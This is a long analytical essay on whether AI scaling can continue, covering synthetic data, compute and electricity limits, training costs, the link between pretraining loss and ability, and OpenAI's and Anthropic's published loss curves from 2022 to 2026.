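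This shows that synthetic text on the web need not ruin future models, though the stories used here were for children and had few rare facts to lose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also written the original stories, so even the "real" data came from models. But avoiding collapse isn't enough for developers who are short of text. They need synthetic data that makes a model better than the human text alone would.

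There is some evidence that models can get more out of the same data. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model reached a lower loss than the first. It had no new facts to learn from, so it must have got more out of the old ones, much as an ensemble does.

Rewriting human text is a more common method. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used a model to turn web documents into questions, tables and other formats, up to 16 times each. This helped small models more than repeating the original documents did, but the advantage shrank as models grew. Extrapolating from models of up to 600 million parameters, they predict that paraphrasing will be ineffective at 7 billion and above. However, the model that did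 the rewriting had only 1.7 billion parameters, so its text probably wouldn't help a much larger model very much, though text from a stronger model might.

There is less evidence about large runs. Qin and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which the company DatologyAI applied rephrasing at the scale of trillions of tokens, and another study in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times as fast. Faster training saves compute, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a model will end up more capable from the same human text, which is what matters once that text runs out.

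The case for synthetic data is strongest in subjects where a program can check the result. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems that was trained entirely on synthetic data. A checker adds information the model lacks by separating right answers from wrong ones. Nothing comparable exists for history or most ordinary conversation, so training on checked data could make a model much stronger in mathematics and code than in other areas.

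### Chips and electricity

The compute used in the largest training runs is still growing fast. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026, which show continued exponential growth, although the figures for recent models are uncertain.

A current chip sustains roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. A one-gigawatt site could therefore power about 670,000 chips. In 100 days they would perform 5.8 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 60 times what most of the 2026 Claude models took. If a developer gave the whole site to one pretraining run for that long, the power would be enough for about three years of fourfold annual growth. No developer is likely to do so, because companies need most of their chips for serving customers, reinforcement learning and experiments.

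After that, supplying enough chips and power becomes difficult. The run that would use up the text, at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, would need 5.8 million such chips for 100 days and draw 8.7 gigawatts, the output of eight or nine large nuclear reactors. If chips do 40% more operations per unit of energy each year, fourfold annual growth in compute still almost triples the power needed each year. A developer that started from one gigawatt would need about 190 gigawatts five years later, or roughly 40% of the average electricity use of the United States. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that American grids were struggling to supply data centres, and that new transmission lines often take many years. Fourfold growth might last into the early 2030s, but I don't see how it could continue much longer without far more efficient chips.

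Growth in compute can also pause because larger data centres aren't ready yet. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts updates from Epoch AI, reports that no data centre will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects growth to return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028, so a flat year before then would be little evidence about whether scaling can continue. If the largest training runs were still no bigger in 2029, the supply of compute would have become a real obstacle.

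A company can't get round such a pause simply by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run by comparing it with the alternative of waiting, because a company that starts later has better chips, better methods and a larger budget. In a simple version, the compute available to a new run grows g-fold each year and the model has to be ready by a certain date. A run that lasts T years then gets a total proportional to

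T × g^(−T)

which is greatest when T is 1/ln g. For fourfold growth this is 0.72 years, or about nine months, and a company that planned to train for longer would do better to start later. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the limit would rise to about 17 months. Longer runs could therefore soften a slowdown, though only once.

### Who pays

If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, spending on training must almost triple each year for training compute to quadruple. At that rate, a developer that now spends $1 billion on its largest run would spend $1 trillion in six to seven years. That is close to 1% of the world's annual output, the upper limit on spending that Villalobos and colleagues assumed when they projected compute.

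Revenue would have to grow at a similar rate, or investors would have to make up the difference. Suppose a company spends half its revenue on compute. If that spending grows 2.9-fold each year, it will take up all the company's revenue after two years, even if revenue doubles every year. The company could then borrow or sell shares, but only as long as investors believed that revenue would catch up.

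Anthropic's commitments of about $800 billion would come to $100 billion a year if spread evenly over eight years, not counting staff pay. If its revenue stayed well below that for several years, the company would have to raise the money elsewhere or renegotiate. Long contracts could keep data centres going up for some time after the business case had weakened, so construction alone is weak evidence that the growth can continue.

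A company short of money would probably delay its next large pretraining run before it cut the chips that serve paying customers, because the run earns nothing until the model is ready. Pretraining compute could then stop growing while total spending on AI kept rising.

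## Whether lower loss brings more ability

Developers will keep paying for larger training runs only if lower loss makes models better at tasks people want done. Several teams have checked whether it does by comparing base models' loss with their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code.

### A forecast of GPT-4's coding

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind while it was training GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions, both based on much smaller models. One concerned GPT-4's loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. It used models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it was accurate. The other concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For this OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and fitted the formula

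−average(log pass rate) = α / C^k

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. OpenAI recorded its predictions before the training run ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

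A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and very low rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI fitted the formula only to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore shows that a skill improves predictably when small models already have it in a weak form. It does not predict when a model will first solve a problem that all smaller models fail.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

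*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of emergent abilities, which it defines as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

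A model's failure on a task at one scale is weak evidence that next-token prediction can't teach that task. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design or next-token prediction itself might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and the same objective but was trained with about eight times the compute, later beat chance.

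### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the models were improving smoothly and that the scoring produced the jumps. If a task has a 20-token answer and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting every token right is p²⁰, as in LeCun's formula for long answers.

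| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per answer token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 67% |

As models scale up, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but a researcher who counts only fully correct answers sees almost no improvement at first and then a steep rise. A short test makes the rise look even steeper. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly has a 37% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong, so it may appear to lack the ability altogether.

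Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice.

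This explains many of the jumps, but a sum with one wrong digit is still useless to someone who needs the right answer. The rise from 1% to 67% is a real change in what the model is good for, even if the cause is gradual. Wei and colleagues had also noticed that the loss on the correct answers fell while scores were still at chance, in all six tasks where they measured it. They pointed out that they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

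The explanation does not cover every case either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still jumps under other kinds of scoring. It also criticizes the index that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result would fall below the index's cut-off, though most people would call the last increase sudden.

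Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks trained to add in runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other random choices. On sums longer than those in training, the results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around one typical value. They also clustered under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If large language models behave in the same way, a developer that trains only one model of each size could see a jump in ability from one size to the next partly because of luck.

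### Abilities that wait for a certain loss

Chinchilla predicted text better than the much larger Gopher, so model size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared task scores with loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested each on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens.

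The three models had about the same scores at equal loss, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four tasks were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models' scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, which stayed near chance on the same four tasks.

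The threshold remained on the two exams when Du and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the correct option, so all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain it. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, improved before the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to remove jumps from the results of another family of models. But it can improve without any gain in ability. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random guess is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option 25% instead, its score improves to 0.75, but it is still right only a quarter of the time.

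*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small artificial experiments. Larger models needed fewer training examples than smaller ones to learn to resume an earlier sequence, but models of different sizes mostly learned this at about the same loss.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the tokens and text that Du and colleagues used, and they found it by observing models that crossed it. Their study is still the clearest support for the claim that lower loss brings more ability, because they kept the text, tokens and network design the same throughout. Their largest training run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/75 of the amount used for Llama 3.1 405B.

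### When equal loss means equal ability

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that two models with the same loss on the same pretraining data have similar losses on many other tests, even if their network designs are very different. This match does not hold when the pretraining data differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, uses the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the match between loss and ability among models trained on the same data.

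Lower loss also went with better task performance for some methods of stretching a limited supply of text. Kim and colleagues chose their weight decay and ensembles by loss alone, and checked three science and common-sense benchmarks only at the end of the project. Models with lower loss broadly scored better. Qin and colleagues found that the relationship between loss and task performance followed a single curve across runs that expanded the data in different ways. On hard tests such as GSM8K, though, their models were too weak for accuracy to mean much, so they measured the loss on the correct answers instead.

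Even with fixed data, a model with lower loss is sometimes less able. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of the same size and training length that differ only in weight decay. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results on later tasks, but in three of the five groups, some models did worse than others with a higher loss. A developer that chose its training settings by loss alone could end up with a slightly weaker model.

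The exceptions caused by differences in training data matter more, because developers often change their data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same loss on held-out text can perform differently on particular tasks. It proposes giving some tokens more weight than others when averaging the loss. This makes sense because the answer to an arithmetic problem contributes little to an ordinary average.

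### Averages across public models

Although training data matter so much, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found a very close relation between compression and benchmark scores among models from different companies. They measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They used bits per character because losses per token aren't comparable between model families. The correlation between bits per character and the average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every reduction in bits brought a proportional gain in score. A straight line predicted a model's average score to within about three percentage points.

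Huang and colleagues also found a much weaker relation when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or general-knowledge scores with compression of code. They excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the mathematics comparison because the models' training data probably included some of the benchmark questions.

I give this correlation less weight than Du and colleagues' experiment. Companies with more compute tend to have better data and more skilled staff, so their models could lead on both measures without one causing the other. Huang and colleagues also left out weak models, whose scores are noisy, so the straight line doesn't show how an ability first appears. Still, the correlation makes it hard to argue that loss falls only because models get better at predicting commas and common words.

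### Single tasks are less orderly

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) separately re-examined each of 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) improved along a line that one could extend to larger models. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a trend, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

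The 39% measures predictability, so the other 61% can include tasks on which scaling worked, such as those where scores rose suddenly. Some downward trends also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4, which did better than any of the smaller models OpenAI compared it with.

Small details of the method changed the results too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one group's models and improved steadily in another's. The two groups used different networks, prompts and numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test of questions asked in conversation. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code. A company that compares two datasets by loss can therefore pick the wrong one for its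 purpose.

### Forecasting scores directly

Given this disorder, some researchers skip the loss and forecast scores from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple, the largest with 17 billion parameters. They found that if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, accuracy Q follows

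−log Q = A / C^α

This formula is close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4. When fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, it predicted 12 benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of two percentage points. The error on GSM8K was nearly six points.

Krajewski and colleagues also tried first predicting the loss on the correct answers, then using that to predict the score. This made the average error about three times as large. Loss and score were closely related in their models, but errors in the first prediction carried over into the second. They could make reliable forecasts only after models had passed a certain scale, which differed from task to task. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance.

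A forecaster can also predict a model's later scores from its training so far. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learned to do this from public records of other models' training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, against 3.6% for a standard S-shaped formula. This helps a developer that has already begun a training run more than one deciding whether to begin. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most other methods need either models trained at several scales or scores already well above chance.

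van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to forecast from models that score almost nothing. They make the test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution. When half the words of the solution were visible, even a model trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ operations got more than 7% of the GSM8K problems right. A larger hint raises the score in much the same way as more compute does, so they fit one curve to both:

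accuracy ≈ σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, H is the size of the hint, and the β's are constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a series of open models trained in the same way at different scales. For their best forecast, they used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many, to within three percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

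This is a large advance on a 6.7-fold extrapolation, but the 10²³ model already existed, whereas OpenAI recorded its forecast before GPT-4 was finished. The method also depends on training several models at most of the scales. With only one model per scale, the average error over a range of forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, which fits the finding that random seeds affect when an ability appears.

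Ability on a particular task can grow far faster than loss falls, at least for a while, so more compute can help a lot even when the loss formula predicts little improvement. The Delphi models trained with 10²¹ operations solved at most 2% of the GSM8K problems without hints, and the one trained with 10²³ solved 25.9%. Over the same range, the Chinchilla formula with its 2022 constants predicts that loss falls by only about 14%.

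### Why the average is easier to predict

A model's average score can rise smoothly even if it acquires each ability suddenly. Suppose a benchmark covers 100 skills, and a model acquires each one suddenly, at a different loss. The average score then rises one point at a time, and a forecaster can extend the curve without knowing which skill comes next. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned their puzzles this way. The same pattern would explain why Huang and colleagues found a nearly straight line for averages while Lourie and colleagues found irregular results on most individual tasks.

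Hints narrow the gap only for abilities that somebody has already thought to test and has worked solutions to draw hints from. Pachocki's account of which abilities came at which loss has a similar limit, because he gave it after the abilities had appeared.

This asymmetry does little to weaken the case for scaling, which depends on models continuing to gain abilities, even if nobody can predict the order. The case would be seriously weakened if average scores stopped rising while loss kept falling. The asymmetry matters more for developers and regulators, who may expect the next model to be better overall but still not know whether it will be capable of a particular dangerous task.

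## Loss measurements from frontier models, 2022 to 2026

The developers of the largest models kept most of their loss figures secret until November 2026, so outsiders could only guess whether these models were still getting better at prediction. In late 2024, many guessed that they had stopped improving.

### The reported stall

News reports that autumn claimed that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less pretraining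 compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

A shortage of chips explains much of this without any failure of scaling. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the old trend. Josh You estimated that such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. RL offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the compute, at least for a while. He didn't expect anyone to attempt a run that large until 2027.

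None of this showed how the loss had changed. GPT-4.5, for example, turned out to predict text better than its predecessors even though it disappointed its users.

### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured the base models on a fixed set of internal code that it kept out of their training data. The table combines values from a German article, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and a Japanese article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the correct tokens.

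| Model | Released | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| A recent model | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model until 2026. It gave the correct 100-token continuation about 16 times the probability that GPT-4o did. The very large training run therefore improved prediction, as expected from scaling laws, even though customers didn't think the model was worth the price.

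Otherwise the loss hardly moved for years. Mowshowitz points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Some of the models in between probably shared a base model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI had built o1 by giving GPT-4o's base model more RL. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence against the bet, since loss should stop falling when a company stops training larger base models.

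The later fall, from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, is small per token but adds up to 15 over 100 tokens, which makes the correct text e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times as probable. The same code would also take up about 16% less space when compressed. These comparisons assume that the models split the code into the same tokens, which may not be true.

According to KIberblick, Pachocki wrote that the gains in cybersecurity and mathematics he credits to better prediction came at losses below 0.8, and that soon after OpenAI moved to a model near 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know which ones and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. This prediction can be checked only loosely, since almost any striking new ability in that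 range would seem to confirm it.

He also concedes that nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the loss that better prediction could remove if the floor is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6. Near the floor, a small further drop in loss could represent a large advance in modelling what is still predictable.

### How sharply the curve bends

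OpenAI's post mentions a steep acceleration in 2026, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Two days later METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published an estimate of the size of the acceleration in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper plots losses against release dates and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model.

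The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain. Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that it ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend. The range is this wide partly because the earlier slope is so small. The ratio would be 4.9 if that slope were 0.032 instead of 0.022, and 13 if it were 0.012. The acceleration, around 0.13 a year, would hardly change in either case.

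The earlier line also averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released within about a year of each other, and then stayed nearly level except for GPT-4.5. The fall in 2026 is fast, but it follows a pause, and the fall before that pause wasn't slow either.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so part of the progress in 2026 was catching up with a model OpenAI had already trained. If we count only the best base model at each date, loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to a model with a loss of 0.76 in November 2026. That is still roughly a fourfold acceleration, but over 21 months instead of nine.

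On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which begins with Claude 1 in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). METR added a comparison to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

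The end of Anthropic's curve includes three models that the company had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than those before it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Much of the apparent bend could therefore depend on one model that outsiders can't test. The overall fall in loss is much clearer than the bend, since the latest base models at both companies predict held-out text better than any of their predecessors. This is good evidence for the second link of the bet, that loss keeps falling.

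### Why it fell faster

LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the simplest explanation for OpenAI's curve, which is that two years of delayed work arrived at once. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint.

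On this account, OpenAI had far more compute after Spud than it had been using for pretraining and could scale up quickly in several steps. gw guesses that the model behind the mathematics results was GPT-6.2 Astra or one that shared its pretraining, which would put it five to six months after Spud. The largest runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was enough time for one. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

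I find this the most convincing explanation of the breakpoint because it accounts for both the flat years and the date they ended. It also explains why the two companies' curves differ. If faster chips or AI research assistants had caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic's loss curve should have bent about as sharply as OpenAI's, since both companies had access to them. A backlog at OpenAI would affect only OpenAI. But it can't explain why Anthropic's loss may have started falling faster too, so something the companies share may also have contributed.

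More compute could in principle account for the entire fall in loss from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. If each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor, as in the first step of the Chinchilla calculation, the compute required depends on the floor, which is unknown.

| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor, before and after | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
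| 0.3 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 21 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | 85 times |

If GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations, even the last row comes to less than 10²⁷. The calculation uses a rate from a study of ordinary text, so it shows only that the explanation is possible. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for each of the 13 losses.

Anthropic's experience suggests that progress doesn't depend on compute alone. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier were among those trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心. A METR employee, speaking personally in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, thinks efficiency explains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

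Better training data can make training more efficient. Patel and Han's small runs gained about three times as much from data as from recipes, though they doubted that this would hold for large models. Raschka suggests that some future gains may come from deciding how much code to include in pretraining. A company that found a better data mixture could lower its loss suddenly, since the whole improvement would appear in its next base model. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's loss curve separates the effect of data from the effects of network design and compute.

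Help from AI models is a less plausible explanation for the start of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets earlier METR evidence as showing that AI had already made AI research about twice as fast. If loss fell in proportion to the speed of research, this would explain a doubling of the slope but leave a further factor of two to five unexplained. The timing also fits poorly. If a large run takes three or four months, most of the research behind a model from March 2026 must date from 2025 or earlier, when AI models were less useful as assistants.

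AI assistance may matter more from now on. Pachocki thinks AI research could produce a rapid series of results, much like the one in mathematics, and overfeed.news quotes the post as saying that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. If that happened, the loss would keep falling quickly after OpenAI had used up its backlog.

### Doubts about the measurement

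The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. Chance errors from a small test set are unlikely to explain the fall. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens were independent, the average over 40,000 tokens would have a standard error of 0.01. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the true error would be larger, but every model predicted the same code, which cancels much of the error in comparisons. The difference between 0.904 and 0.902 could still be due to chance.

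The code may also be unrepresentative, which is more worrying. All of it comes from one company, and new models may have trained on similar code written by the same people. OpenAI also does most of its programming with Codex. If Codex wrote some of the test code, later models may predict it well because they resemble the model that produced it. OpenAI could address this by reporting the files' dates and repeating the measurement on code that people wrote before 2022.

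Another concern, which Mowshowitz mentions, is that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. If it needed 5% fewer for this code, and both models gave the whole text the same probability, GPT-4o's loss per token would be about 5% higher. Without a correction, the losses would therefore understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat years look flatter than they were.

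This change happened about two years too early to have caused the 2026 break. A new tokenizer could alone explain the drop from 0.876 to 0.76 only if it split the same code into about 15% more tokens. That would make models slower and more expensive to run, so OpenAI would have needed a strong reason to adopt it.

Ord's more specific objection is that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. Vladimir Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 public models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, although losses on individual datasets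 sometimes agreed less well.

This makes it less likely that the fall in OpenAI's losses is confined to code, but doesn't rule it out. A trillion-parameter model will usually beat an 8-billion-parameter one on every kind of text, which alone could produce a strong correlation across the group. Ord's objection is about successive models from one company, where a change in the training mixture could matter more than size. To answer it directly, OpenAI would have to publish the losses of the same 13 models on ordinary prose.

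A more basic problem for judging the bet is that the horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute instead. The curve mixes the effects of compute with those of better methods and changes in what the company chose to train. Release dates can also be months later than training. A steeper curve therefore doesn't mean that added compute produces more improvement than it used to.

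### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful addition would be a list of distinct base models, each with its parameter count, training tokens, pretraining compute and the date its training ended. Researchers could then fit a scaling law to the models that shared a recipe and see whether later models fell on it. If the 2026 models matched the loss GPT-4's recipe would reach with the same compute, the acceleration came from scaling up. If their loss was lower, OpenAI could train one small model with the old recipe and new data, and another with the new recipe and old data, to find out whether the recipe or the data had improved. It would have to repeat this at several sizes, because gains in small runs don't always carry over to large ones.

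To compare companies' models, an independent body could collect prose, code and scientific writing produced after all the models had finished training. Each company would report its base model's loss on each collection in bits per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Capability indexes show no matching break in 2026, but they couldn't replace this test because RL and longer answers also affect their scores.

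OpenAI's next models will help test the idea of a backlog, even if companies publish only their models' loss. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4's release and November 2026, including both the flat years and the sudden fall. If OpenAI has caught up and returns to that pace, a model at 0.76 in November 2026 should have a successor near 0.72 a year later. If METR's later slope continues, the successor should be near 0.60, and OpenAI should reach 0.70 within about five months. A loss still close to 0.76 at the end of 2027, after a much larger pretraining run, would count against the bet unless other signs suggested that 0.76 was already close to the floor.

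## How much progress comes from reinforcement learning instead

RL can improve a chatbot without changing its base model's loss. To find out how much of the improvement comes from pretraining, researchers therefore compare models that have about the same loss but were trained differently after pretraining. This comparison requires a measure of ability that works for both weak and strong models.

### A common scale for ability

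A single benchmark can't provide such a measure. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It uses a statistical method that examiners also use to compare people who sat different tests. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

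score = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 130 should then score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%.

Epoch AI scaled its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166. It scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering,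 a difference the overall score doesn't show. The index also shares its benchmarks' faults, including that developers can train for them.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o and o3. The table lists OpenAI's published losses, the scores 机器之心 reports for Anthropic's internal version of the index, and the scores on Epoch AI's public version.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
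|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Anthropic's version adds many private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public version's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. The two versions agree to within two points for these four models.

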